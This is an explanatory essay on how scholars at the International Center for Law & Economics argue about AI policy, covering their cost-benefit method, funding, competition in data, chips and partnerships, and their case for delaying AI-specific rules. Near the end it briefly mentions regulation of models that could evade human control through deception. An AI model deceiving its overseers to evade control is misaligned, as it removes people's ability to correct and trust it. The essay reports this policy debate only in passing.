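# How scholars at the International Center for Law and Economics write about AI policy

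## Who writes about AI at ICLE, and what approach do they share?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a nonprofit research organisation in Portland, Oregon, that applies economics to law and regulation. Geoffrey Manne, a former law professor, founded it in 2009. Scholars in law and economics study legal rules by their incentives, costs and benefits. If a rule makes drivers pay for the accidents they cause, these scholars ask how it changes the way people drive, and at what cost, before they ask whether it is fair. The Law & Economics Center at George Mason University, which teaches the same approach to public officials, describes laws as "incentives to influence human behavior".

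The International Center for Law & Economics says in its mission statement that it aims to bring these methods into public debate because it believes they lead to "efficient policy solutions that promote consumer welfare and global economic growth". It describes itself as nonpartisan and works with more than fifty academic affiliates and research centres. Academic affiliates are professors employed elsewhere whom ICLE lists as associated with it, and they do not necessarily share the staff's views. According to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's reference site on advocacy groups, ICLE's legal name is the International Policy Network US. It shares that name with a London think tank that promoted limited government and free markets until it closed in 2011. Julian Morris, who co-founded the London group, became a senior scholar and board member at ICLE.

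ICLE's staff have written about AI steadily since 2023. They mostly want governments to delay AI-specific rules, a policy that ICLE calls strategic forbearance. They also doubt that data and computing power protect the largest technology companies from competition.

They make these arguments in several formats, which ICLE's website sorts into regulatory comments, scholarship by affiliates, popular articles, presentations and interviews, and posts from Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog that Manne co-founded. The blog is older than ICLE, and Manne's archive there includes a post from January 2006. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, now a senior scholar at ICLE, criticised the European Union's draft AI law on the blog in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

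A regulatory comment is a written submission that anyone may send in answer to a government agency's public request for views. ICLE's comments name individual authors but state the organisation's position, and ICLE sometimes issues a press statement with them, such as *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025). A signed blog post or newspaper article is better read as its author's own opinion. ICLE's scholars also give interviews, which reach a wider audience. Kristian Stout, its director of innovation policy, discussed generative AI and copyright on a Baton Rouge radio programme, which ICLE links to on its page *How Will the Law Deal with AI Getting Facts Wrong?*

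### The staff

Manne leads the research agenda. Before founding ICLE, he practised antitrust law at Latham & Watkins, according to the biography he gave the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) for a committee hearing, and then taught at Lewis & Clark Law School. He took leave from teaching from 2006 to 2009 to build up Microsoft's academic outreach in law and economics, according to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organisation. The job was in Microsoft's legal department, according to ICLE's page *Geoffrey A. Manne*. Microsoft has since become one of the companies with the most at stake in AI policy, though Manne left well before the current AI boom.

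ICLE still listed Manne as president in October 2026. His colleagues' titles come from ICLE's staff page as of 30 May 2026, and some may have changed since.

Dirk Auer directs competition policy at ICLE. He joined in 2018, took his current post in 2022, and also teaches European competition law at the University of Liège. Lazar Radic and Mario Zúñiga are senior scholars in the same field. Radic is an assistant professor of law at IE University in Madrid and studies newer competition laws written for digital platforms. Zúñiga is a former member of Peru's competition commission.

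Stout is the scholar who covers AI policy specifically. Before moving into law, he was a web developer, the chief technology officer of an internet company and a lecturer in computer science at Rutgers University. Manne introduced him to readers of Truth on the Market as a technology professional and entrepreneur with more than ten years' experience. Ben Sperry and Barczentewicz are among the senior scholars who cover innovation policy alongside him. Sperry, a former public defender in Pennsylvania, writes mainly about online speech and platforms. Early in his career, he held a Google Policy Fellowship at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Barczentewicz is an associate professor at the University of Surrey who works on privacy and technology law in Britain and the EU.

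Brian Albrecht, the chief economist, left an assistant professorship at Kennesaw State University for ICLE in 2022 and writes a newsletter, Economic Forces. Eric Fruits, the director of economic research, also runs a consulting firm and appears in court as an expert witness. Gus Hurwitz, who directs the law and economics programmes, was a trial attorney in the Justice Department's antitrust division and then a law professor at Nebraska. He now also holds a post at the University of Pennsylvania's law school.

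Of the ten, only Albrecht and Fruits have doctorates in economics. Most of the others are lawyers who use economics, and none trained as an AI researcher. Their expertise is in regulation and markets, so they rely on other people's technical work for claims about what AI systems can do.

These are ICLE's main filings on AI with the US government:

- 12 June 2023, to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, on AI accountability. Signatories: Stout, Albrecht, Barczentewicz, Fruits, Manne and Morris.
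- 7 July 2023, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on national priorities for AI. When the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) cited this filing later, it gave the organisation as author and no individual names.
- 27 October 2025, to the same White House office, on regulatory reform for AI. Signatories: Fruits, Sperry and Stout.

Only ICLE staff signed the first and last of these filings. ICLE may have filed others in 2024 and since October 2025.

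### The shared method

The filings follow a standard procedure in the economics of regulation. The analyst first looks for a market failure, a situation in which people's voluntary dealings leave them worse off than they need be. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river, because people downstream bear a cost that the factory's customers do not pay. Another example is a seller who hides a defect. The analyst then looks for a remedy that fits the failure and recommends it only if its benefits exceed its costs.

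Invented figures can illustrate the last step. Suppose that faulty AI hiring software causes $12 million of losses a year, and that a licensing scheme for all such software would prevent $10 million of them. Compliance would cost $4 million, and the scheme would keep products worth $8 million to their users off the market. The scheme would prevent most of the losses, but it fails the test because its costs exceed its benefits by $2 million. A narrower rule that prevents $7 million of losses, at $1 million in compliance and $1 million in lost products, has a net benefit of $5 million. An economist would choose the narrower rule and accept the remaining harm.

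Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) put the procedure in legal terms in their June 2023 filing, *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They argue that when someone can point to a tangible harm, officials should first ask which existing laws already deal with it and whether AI changes how those laws apply. Officials should consider new controls only if the harm is of a new kind or falls outside every existing legal regime. Even then, they must weigh the technology's harmful uses against its harmless and beneficial ones.

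They use the camera as an example. A burglar may photograph a house before breaking in, and a voyeur may film people in secret. The law punishes the burglary and the secret filming, but nobody proposes an accountability framework for cameras in general. For the balancing step, they cite the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder. Film and television companies wanted Sony held liable when customers copied programmes unlawfully. The Court refused, five votes to four, because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Copyright holders could still pursue illegal copying, and Congress created no licensing regime for video recorders.

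Because they focus on particular harms, the six signatories are also wary of "AI" as a legal category. The term covers language models, image generators and the recommendation software of an online shop, and a definition broad enough to include them all may include nearly all software. They call the mistake of grouping such different things together "regulatory overaggregation". They cite privacy law as a warning, since the sale of phone-location data to bounty hunters, embarrassing publicity and the malicious sharing of intimate pictures have little in common beyond the word "privacy". They prefer the approach of intellectual property law, in which copyright and patents share some ideas but have separate statutes. They also cite the Obama administration's 2011 decision to regulate nanotechnology by its applications.

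The camera comparison works best when the danger lies in what one user does with a tool. It helps less when the tool itself is dangerous, as when a general-purpose model can find security flaws in software for anyone who asks. Stout and colleagues also treat harms and benefits unevenly. They tell officials to set aside "thought experiments about speculative harms", but to "take very seriously the massive benefits these technologies might provide", though both are forecasts. A cost-benefit test that counts possible benefits but not possible harms will tend to come out against regulation. This result comes from how the signatories apply the test, since an analyst could include an uncertain harm by multiplying it by its probability.

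### Rules in advance and enforcement after harm

Much of the disagreement between ICLE and its opponents is about whether the law should act before or after harm occurs. A rule set in advance requires companies to take steps before anyone has suffered harm, such as obtaining a licence or having a model audited before release. Every company covered by the rule bears its cost, including the careful ones. Under enforcement after harm, companies can release what they like, but those that defraud customers, discriminate or sell dangerous products face lawsuits and penalties. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful, and since they usually know their own products better than a regulator does, they can look for the cheapest precaution themselves.

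ICLE's staff generally prefer the second approach. The summary of ICLE's October 2025 filing, *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, lists fraud, discrimination and product-safety laws as statutes that already apply to AI. Economists of law have long accepted that this approach has weak points. Victims may be unable to discover who injured them, or may each have lost too little to sue. A company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less where the possible harm is largest. Money cannot make up for some losses. Where these conditions hold, the same cost-benefit reasoning that ICLE uses strongly supports setting rules in advance.

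Antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels, mostly works after the fact, although agencies review large mergers before they go through. ICLE's competition scholars judge cases by the consumer-welfare test, which American courts have followed since the late 1970s. Under this test, a court considers how a merger or business practice affects consumers through prices, output, quality and new products. Harm to a rival does not count by itself. A large company that wins half of a competitor's customers with a better product has broken no law, because consumers gain. But if it pays shops to refuse the competitor's product and then raises its own prices, consumers lose and the case against it is strong. Critics of the test want antitrust to protect workers, small firms and political life from concentrated private power as well. The test is hard to apply in AI because many products are free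 or sold below cost, so a court can learn little from prices and has to estimate what quality and innovation would have been without the disputed conduct.

### Funding

Individuals, foundations and businesses fund ICLE's work. According to InfluenceWatch, ICLE does not name them. InfluenceWatch identified three from the donors' own tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute, which gave $592,000 in 2021; the Sarah Scaife Foundation, which gave $125,000 in 2022; and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which gave $100,000 in 2022. The first two support free-market causes generally. The third is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

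About one dollar in eight of this $817,000 came from the technology industry. That proportion may not hold for ICLE's budget as a whole. American foundations and trade associations must publish the grants they make, but ordinary companies don't have to, so a direct payment from a company to ICLE would not appear in these records. It is therefore unclear how much AI developers give to ICLE, if anything. It is also unclear how ICLE answers questions about its donors, since InfluenceWatch prints no reply from it. ICLE publishes monthly "Donor Updates" on its website, but judging by the title, these are probably newsletters for donors rather than lists of them.

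Other think tanks disclose more about their donors. Brookings (2026) lists its donors by size of gift and does not let corporations give anonymously; for the second half of 2025, it reported gifts of between $500,000 and $999,999 each from Amazon and Google's charitable arm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation names Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors on its page *Our Supporters*. Readers can therefore see whether an argument serves a donor's interests.

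In a speech at Fordham University, Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, complained of "a pervasive breakdown in the distinction between expertise and advocacy in competition policy". He described an appeals court that had relied on an economic study without knowing that the defendants had paid its author. His complaint was general and is not evidence about ICLE in particular.

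A donor list also doesn't predict what an organisation will argue. In *Working the Refs*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 58 organisations that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon. They included the Mercatus Center, which is usually sceptical of regulation, and the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement against large companies. Who paid for the research doesn't change whether more data keeps improving an AI product, or whether fraud law covers a deceptive chatbot. Undisclosed money is a reason to check the parts of an argument that readers cannot easily see, especially what evidence the author left out.

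## Do data and computing power protect the largest technology companies from competition in AI?

Competition agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan fear that the companies that dominate search, online shopping and social media will come to dominate AI as well. Tyagi (2025), in *Decoding Competition Concerns in Generative AI*, lists their reasons. New firms face high barriers to entry and depend on the large platforms for computing infrastructure. Network effects may tip the market towards a single winner. The platforms can also build AI models into products that people already use. Many officials believe they acted too late against Google and Facebook. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, said that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI".

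ICLE's competition scholars think the officials have misread the past. Manne and Auer argued this in February 2024 in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, which is mainly about data. That July, Manne, Auer, Stout, Radic and Zúñiga made the same argument to the US Justice Department in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, adding partnerships and market definition. In November, the same five sent a longer version with the same title to Japan's Fair Trade Commission, with a new part on chips.

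### Data

A search engine is the usual example of a data network effect. The company learns from each query and click which results people want. It uses this to improve its rankings, which attracts more users, whose clicks improve the rankings further. A newcomer with a better idea may still lose because it gets too few clicks to develop that idea. Some economists also argue that a platform can use its data to win in a neighbouring market too. The European Commission acted on a similar fear in 2020, when it let Google buy Fitbit only on condition that Google kept Fitbit data out of its advertising business.

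If data protected the largest technology companies from competition in AI, Google or Meta should have won the chatbot market. Manne and Auer point out that Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations, and Google had worked on AI for a decade. OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network, yet ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch. In April 2023, ChatGPT drew 206.7 million unique visitors, while Google's Bard drew 19.5 million. Startups also led in image generation, even though Google and Meta own picture and video libraries.

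Manne and Auer's main explanation is that extra data brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly after training on a million examples, and gains ten points whenever its developer multiplies the examples by ten. It then needs nine million more examples to reach 70%, and another ninety million to reach 80%. A company with a huge collection therefore has a much smaller lead in accuracy than in data. Manne and Auer conclude that having enough data matters more than having the most. They cite a 2019 review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found "little evidence of economies of scale and scope in digital data".

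In the invented example, if customers will pay only for a model that scores 80%, then "enough" data means a hundred million examples, and a startup with ten million cannot compete even if data beyond a hundred million adds little. Manne and Auer do not estimate how much data is enough for a leading AI model, and Tucker's review came out three years before ChatGPT.

They also argue that a platform's data is often the wrong kind. Someone starting a ride-hailing company would learn more from taxi records than from Facebook profiles, and Uber had no customer data when it began competing with taxi firms that had it. Product design can also matter more than data. Google overtook Yahoo with a better way of ranking pages, and TikTok grew quickly although Instagram had far more users. Developers can also replace some real data with synthetic (computer-generated) data, or get better results from a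 smaller, carefully chosen collection.

Some of their technical evidence is weak. To show that OpenAI trains largely on public data, they cite GSM8K, a set of several thousand school mathematics problems that developers use to teach or test arithmetic reasoning. It is a tiny fraction of a general chatbot's training data. They also quote a computer scientist praising a small model that did well with little data, but its developers had trained it for a few specific tasks.

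Manne and Auer also object to the concept of data as a barrier to entry. Companies use data to improve their products or cut their prices, so they argue that calling data a barrier is close to calling competition itself one. The consumer-welfare test supports them. But merger review concerns future effects, and customers who gain from a better product this year can lose later if no rival is left.

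Events over the next two years support Manne and Auer's argument about data from older platforms. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. The comparison leaves out a stronger version of Meta's model, but the gap is still wide given Meta's store of conversations and Anthropic's lack of a social network.

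Data from the chatbots themselves may protect companies more than other data does. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, sees data network effects that produce monopolies in search, but does not see them in AI models. It adds that AI companies could create such effects by harvesting user data and drawing on search data. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If their conversations improve its models in ways that rivals cannot match, that data will protect OpenAI at least as much as Google. The signatories of the Japanese filing concede that particular data can matter. They expect Japanese firms to have an advantage in products for Japan because those products need Japanese data.

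### Chips and cloud computing

The argument about computing power is that a larger company can spread the cost of training over more sales. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and each additional answer then costs little. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent, a company that sells ten billion answers spends 11 cents per answer, while a rival that sells one billion spends $1.01. Even if both had the same data, the larger company could make a profit at a price that would ruin the smaller one.

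Developers also have few suppliers. According to a column on interest.co.nz, many AI companies spend more than 80% of the money they raise on computing, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI graphics processors. Most developers rent the chips from cloud companies, and the largest of these, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offer their own AI models. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that such a company could favour its own services over competitors'. When a company harms rivals by denying them something they need, antitrust lawyers call it input foreclosure.

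Manne and Auer barely discuss computing in their February paper. The July filing quotes Kanter, then the antitrust chief, on the advantage that data and computing power give dominant firms, but discusses only data at length. In November, Manne and colleagues argue that AMD and Intel make chips that compete with Nvidia's, although they admit that Intel is behind. They add that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are developing their own chips. They argue that if Nvidia raised its prices, makers of other chips would have a reason to switch to AI chips, as Nvidia once moved into AI from video games. They also think Nvidia would not gain by refusing to supply AI developers, because it would lose the sales.

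The last point is persuasive for Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, but less so for a cloud company that also sells a model. If that company turns away a rival developer, it loses the rent but may win the rival's customers, who could be worth more. The argument about in-house chips has a similar weakness. Google's chips compete with Nvidia's, but a startup that rents them depends on Google instead of Nvidia, and Google's model competes with the startup's own.

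The five authors also say that Nvidia's share, which the Japanese commission put at about 80%, could be much lower if the commission counted other processors that can run AI. This is a dispute about market definition, the step in an antitrust case where a court decides which products compete with each other. Radic has worked on this question with co-authors. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. In its response to the EU's first review of the act, ICLE cites Radic and Stout (2024) when it repeats its objection to treating "AI" as a single category, and it concludes that the EU should not list AI as a category of platform under the law.

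Radic and his four co-authors give the full argument in the Justice Department filing. AI has several layers, including chips, data, algorithms and applications, and each may contain several markets. In the applications layer, AI products often compete with things that are not AI. A language model competes with human translators and customer-service staff, and buyers may see no difference between a spell-checker that uses AI and one that does not. An agency that ignores these substitutes will define the market too narrowly and find market power that does not exist. Radic and his co-authors would therefore start by asking who the customers are and whether AI changes the product enough to create a separate market.

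Defining a market by what customers can really substitute is sound antitrust method, but it does not always favour the defendant, because it may also shrink the market. Manne and colleagues want to count ordinary central processors alongside Nvidia's chips. Those processors are a reasonable choice for running a small model, but a company training one of the most capable models could not use them at any sensible cost. For that customer, Nvidia's share of the relevant market is probably closer to the commission's figure than to theirs.

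Albrecht argued in City Journal in February 2025 that a monopolist's power over an input depends on how badly its customers need that input. The Chinese startup DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, after reportedly spending only $5 million on computing. When engineers learn to run a model on a processor that costs less than $1,000 instead of $40,000, Albrecht reasoned, Nvidia can no longer charge whatever it likes, even if nobody else makes a comparable chip. He wrote that no regulator had predicted this, so officials who guard today's "key inputs" may be guarding the wrong ones. Khan had cited DeepSeek as a warning about entrenched monopolies, and Albrecht replied that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the monopolies were truly entrenched.

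Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some people would treat DeepSeek as a reason to end oversight and let the largest companies grow more powerful. The $5 million figure covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. A cheaper method does not necessarily help small firms, because a rich company can adopt it too and still train on far more chips.

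Spending since then suggests that computing power remains a serious barrier to building a leading model. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this spending is on AI, and Meta's results show that heavy spending doesn't guarantee the best model. Even so, few startups can pay for computing on this scale without help from one of these companies or from very rich investors.

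Albrecht's argument holds up better for models slightly behind the best ones. The July filing quotes Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thought that two or three good open models might be enough to restrain the companies that charge for theirs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying for its training. In December 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the strongest closed models. A business therefore has a cheap alternative unless it needs the best model. But every open model still depends on some company being willing to pay for its training and give it away.

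### Partnerships

Startups have largely solved the problem of cost by accepting money and computing power from the large platforms. Agencies worry that an investor may use such a deal to control or weaken a future competitor. The FTC opened an inquiry in January 2024. In ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on the FTC's AI Investigation*, Albrecht says the inquiry "has a flavor of 'we need to do something, and this is something'".

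Manne and colleagues examine three deals in the Justice Department filing. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which investors valued at $18.4 billion, for a stake of roughly 22%. Press reports indicated that the stake came without a board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft had paid $16 million for less than 1% of Mistral, a French developer worth $2.1 billion. It had also hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues found no reports that any of the deals barred the startup from working with others.

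The scholars also argue that large platforms' investments in AI startups increase competition. A large platform can invest quickly because the sums are small relative to its own value, and it already owns the data centres that a startup needs. If each side must spend heavily on equipment or software that is useful only to the other, a shareholding also reduces the temptation for either to demand better terms once the money is spent. In their view, a ban on these investments would help OpenAI, the market leader, by cutting off its rivals' funds.

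The three deals do not include the most important one, Microsoft's with OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and a footnote in the filing quotes two law professors who put its stake at 49%. The scholars use OpenAI throughout as proof that a startup can beat the largest technology companies. OpenAI did beat Google and Meta, but with the money and data centres of a company as large as either. This is good evidence that data did not protect the incumbents, but much weaker evidence that a developer can succeed without the backing of one of them.

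A shareholding may also be a poor measure of influence. An investor that owns a fifth of a startup, supplies its computing and sells its model to cloud customers can affect its plans without a seat on the board. The authors looked for control and exclusivity because these matter in merger law, and they were right that neither was apparent. But they offer no evidence on whether a startup would cut its prices to compete with its own supplier.

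Japan's commission had also asked whether the platforms were monopolizing skilled staff. Manne and colleagues reply that all eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper behind modern language models have left Google. Seven founded companies and the eighth joined OpenAI. That shows how hard it is to keep talented people, although in the Inflection deal a large company hired some such people back.

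### Distribution and the Google search case

A developer with a good model still has to reach customers. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* distinguishes input foreclosure from customer foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of devices or operating systems to keep rivals away from users. A phone maker might install its own assistant on every phone and block other assistants from reading the screen or sending messages. Such restrictions matter more as people begin to use AI agents, which need access to other software to carry out tasks such as booking a trip.

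One reason to think that established companies will use such advantages badly is counter-positioning, a strategy in which a newcomer does something that its established rival could copy only by damaging its own business. Thibault Schrepel, a competition-law scholar, explains the strategy in *Competition Is One Prompt Away*, a short 2023 piece for the Network Law Review that the International Center for Law & Economics lists on its website. Netflix, for example, charged no late fees when Blockbuster was earning $800 million a year from them. Blockbuster lost that income when it dropped its late fees in 2004.

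Schrepel thought that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had put Google in the same position by adding ChatGPT. Google made $148.95 billion of its $256.74 billion revenue in 2021 from search advertising, and it earns more when people click on several results and search again. A chatbot gives one answer, so Google would lose clicks if it offered a chatbot and might lose users if it didn't. Manne and Auer similarly suggest that the platforms' existing services may have held them back. But the challenger in Schrepel's example belonged to Microsoft, and counter-positioning works only until the incumbent decides to accept the loss.

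Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had passed one billion monthly users. OpenAI reports weekly users, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Google's audience is no longer only a tenth the size of ChatGPT's. Manne and Auer had allowed for this, writing that the platforms' capabilities might become an advantage once AI companies had to make money and grow, and that OpenAI's strongest competition might come from the platforms. The recovery also fits the critics' account, because Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search page. User numbers don't separate the growth that came from a better model from the growth that came through those channels.

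A US court has already judged how much AI threatens Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let Google keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Nylen (2025), in *Will AI disrupt Google's dominance of search?*, reports that Mehta ordered little change partly because he expected AI to bring new competition. She cites two podcast hosts who called Bard's disastrous launch a blessing in disguise for Google.

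ProMarket's *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search* (2025) disputes the judge's premise that generative AI came from outside search. It argues that generative AI grew out of search technology, that Google developed much of it, and that startups must buy from or sell through the large companies at several stages. The criticism is strong on distribution, since a company that controls the default can place its own chatbot there. It is weaker on who can build a good model, because OpenAI and Anthropic used Google's published research and caught up with Google or passed it.

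ICLE has since moderated its position on distribution. Its white paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* accepts that "incumbent firms still control key inputs and access points", including cloud infrastructure and distribution channels. It maintains that network effects are weaker in AI models, because one user gains little directly when another joins, and that the success of new firms shows barriers are lower than officials expected. It also cites, as a reason for reassurance, the EU's measures to open Android to AI services that compete with Gemini. Ferrari (2026), in *AI is 'natural experiment' for EU gatekeepers' rules, EU official says*, reports that work on these measures was still under way in June 2026. If the measures are part of the reason not to worry about distribution, then rules set in advance are helping to protect competition.

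### Would intervention make things worse?

Manne and Auer expect most remedies to backfire. They argue that agencies that keep Google, Meta and Amazon out of AI markets would remove the companies best able to challenge OpenAI. This is a good argument against blocking a new product or a small investment, but it does not apply to a rule that lets a platform compete while stopping it from shutting rivals out of its phones or cloud.

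Manne and Auer's argument against data sharing in AI rests on a mathematical model by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. In the model, companies offer customers good terms partly to collect data that will help them later. If the law makes them share the data, winning a customer is worth less, and they offer worse terms. Consumers lose when the companies are evenly matched, but they gain when one company is far ahead, because sharing makes the others stronger. Chatbots in 2026 look more like the first case and search more like the second, so the model lends some support to Mehta's order in search.

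Manne and Auer use the same model to criticise privacy law. A newcomer learns more than an incumbent from each extra piece of data, so limits on collection hurt the newcomer more. They note that this matters only if the data is useful to AI services. This objection to privacy law should carry less weight the more firmly one accepts their main claim that data is rarely decisive.

Their opponents reply that delay also does harm. A Brookings commentary argues that the largest technology companies grew through anticompetitive conduct and that AI needs an open market in which they cannot take over new ideas. Antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and waited almost five years for a remedy, long enough for a company to make its position permanent. During those five years, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and gave Google its first serious competition in two decades, the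 kind of change Albrecht says no regulator can foresee. In November 2025, another judge dismissed the FTC's case against Meta, and Albrecht published a column that used the case as an example of what not to do with AI.

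## Should governments wait before writing rules specific to AI?

Staff at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) think governments should wait, provided that officials use the time to learn. The fullest statement of this view is an October 2025 filing by Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout. They call the policy "strategic forbearance". Under it, agencies and courts would keep applying the laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, agencies would collect evidence on how AI systems fail in practice, and legislators would write new rules only where that evidence reveals a gap in existing law.

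The three authors give examples of existing law being applied to AI. In 2025 the FTC completed an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, which had allegedly programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants. These were easy cases because DoNotPay's false claim was public and the alleged age discrimination was explicit. SafeRent is a better example. Tenants argued that its screening system put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage by counting credit history, and the Justice Department supported them under a housing law that long predates AI.

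Fruits, Sperry and Stout do not want agencies to wait before changing old rules, many of which were written for machines operated by people. Federal aviation rules, for example, require a pilot to have a pilot's certificate and a medical certificate, but an autonomous aircraft has no human pilot. They would instead test the aircraft's performance, such as how well it detects hazards and handles faults. In the meantime, they want agencies to grant more waivers and run more trials.

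ICLE's proposal on lending is hard to reconcile with the promise to apply existing law, because it would relax a technology-neutral law to make room for AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes lenders give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whatever technology they use. ICLE's filing lists this duty as an obstacle to AI, since some models cannot produce clear reasons, and asks Congress to accept less complete explanations. ICLE argues that the law's real aim is equal treatment of similar applicants, but reasons also help rejected applicants spot mistakes in their credit files.

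### How the position developed

In a March 2022 brief for ICLE (2022), Mikołaj Barczentewicz argued that the definitions in the EU's draft AI Act could make it a law governing all software, and that its ban on "social scoring" might cover the risk scores that lenders and insurers use. When the European Parliament adopted the act two years later, he said in an ICLE statement (2024) that it was hard to tell whether it would have much effect, good or bad. ICLE has since taken a harder line, naming the act to the US Trade Representative as a barrier to American exports and investment, according to its *Spotlight November 2025* (2025).

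In the United States, ICLE began in June 2023 by opposing a central AI regulator and a general licensing scheme. It argued that a rule costing each company $1 million a year would hardly affect OpenAI but could keep a startup out of the market. A month later, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Stout, 2023) called for rules that respond to known and likely harms rather than try to prevent every possible risk. In March 2024, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Stout, 2024) urged regulators not to favour open or closed development, but accepted stricter review for high-risk uses such as policing and defence. After Donald Trump's election that November, *The AI Legislative Puzzle* (Stout, 2024) advised Congress not to rush a bill through before the new government took office.

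The March 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan were more open to AI-specific rules than ICLE's later work. ICLE asked for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, but paired it with minimum transparency standards for each type of AI. It also accepted that a proportionate, risk-based framework could work. The October filing mentions the transparency standards only in a footnote and leaves them out of its recommendations.

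In March 2026 the White House published its own legislative proposals, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stout, in a statement from ICLE (2026), called them "a welcome set of guidelines" that focused on harms and relied on existing institutions where possible, though he feared that Congress would show less restraint. The first part of the framework says that AI services must take measures to protect children. That duty is specific to AI, so Stout's case for waiting evidently allows some AI-specific rules.

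### Option value

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a costly decision until more is known. Fruits, Sperry and Stout argue that a premature rule locks in its costs and prevents officials from learning what companies and customers would have done without it. They also draw on Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who explain that bad rules last because they have the force of law and market competition doesn't remove them. If Amazon Prime had been a poor idea, by contrast, customers would have ignored it and competitors would have gained. Hurwitz and Manne therefore want agencies to treat regulation as a process of discovery, in which officials assume they may be asking the wrong questions and build in ways to find out.

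Some invented figures illustrate when waiting is better. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a rule against it costs $10 billion. That money is wasted if the danger is not real, so the expected waste from acting now is 0.9 × $10 billion, or $9 billion. If officials wait, they will learn whether the danger is real, but a real danger will do some damage first. If that damage is $10 billion, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, and waiting is much better. If the damage is $200 billion, the expected loss is $20 billion, and officials should act now. The two choices are equal when the damage is $90 billion.

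The result also depends on how easily governments can reverse a rule. If legislators can repeal an unneeded rule after it has cost only $2 billion, the expected waste falls to $1.8 billion, and acting now is better whenever the damage exceeds $18 billion. Fruits, Sperry and Stout recommend that new AI rules should expire or come up for regular review. That is sensible, but it weakens their case for waiting, because a mistaken early rule would cost less. American AI policy has been fairly easy to reverse so far. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025.

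Harm can be irreversible too. The October filing takes option value from a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about preserving natural areas. The irreversible act in their article is development, since nobody can restore a wild valley after building on it, so option value is a reason to delay it. Applied to AI, their reasoning favours delaying whichever step is harder to reverse, and for some dangers that will be the release of a model. Stout (2025), who argues at length for strategic forbearance in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, grants in the same paper that too little regulation of a general-purpose technology can do damage across the whole economy, as too much can.

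The filing also quotes *Maximin*, a 2020 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on regulators who cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it is a poor rule for most regulation and warns that precaution can mean giving up enormous gains. But he lists the inability to assign probabilities among the conditions in which the rule may make sense, so his article gives ICLE less support than the footnote implies.

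ICLE's scholars have said rather little about catastrophe, although the size of the harm can decide whether governments should wait. In June 2023 ICLE rejected the fear of a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity as a basis for new rules. It reasoned that current systems were only "advanced prediction engines", but conceded that it might have to revisit this view as the technology progressed. In 2024 Stout called chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "obvious subjects for regulatory control". But he objected when President Biden's executive order also covered models that could evade human control through deception, because he thought the phrase could cover almost any general-purpose model. ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* says that problems on the scale of existential risk belong with Congress and not with the states, which leaves open when Congress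 should act.

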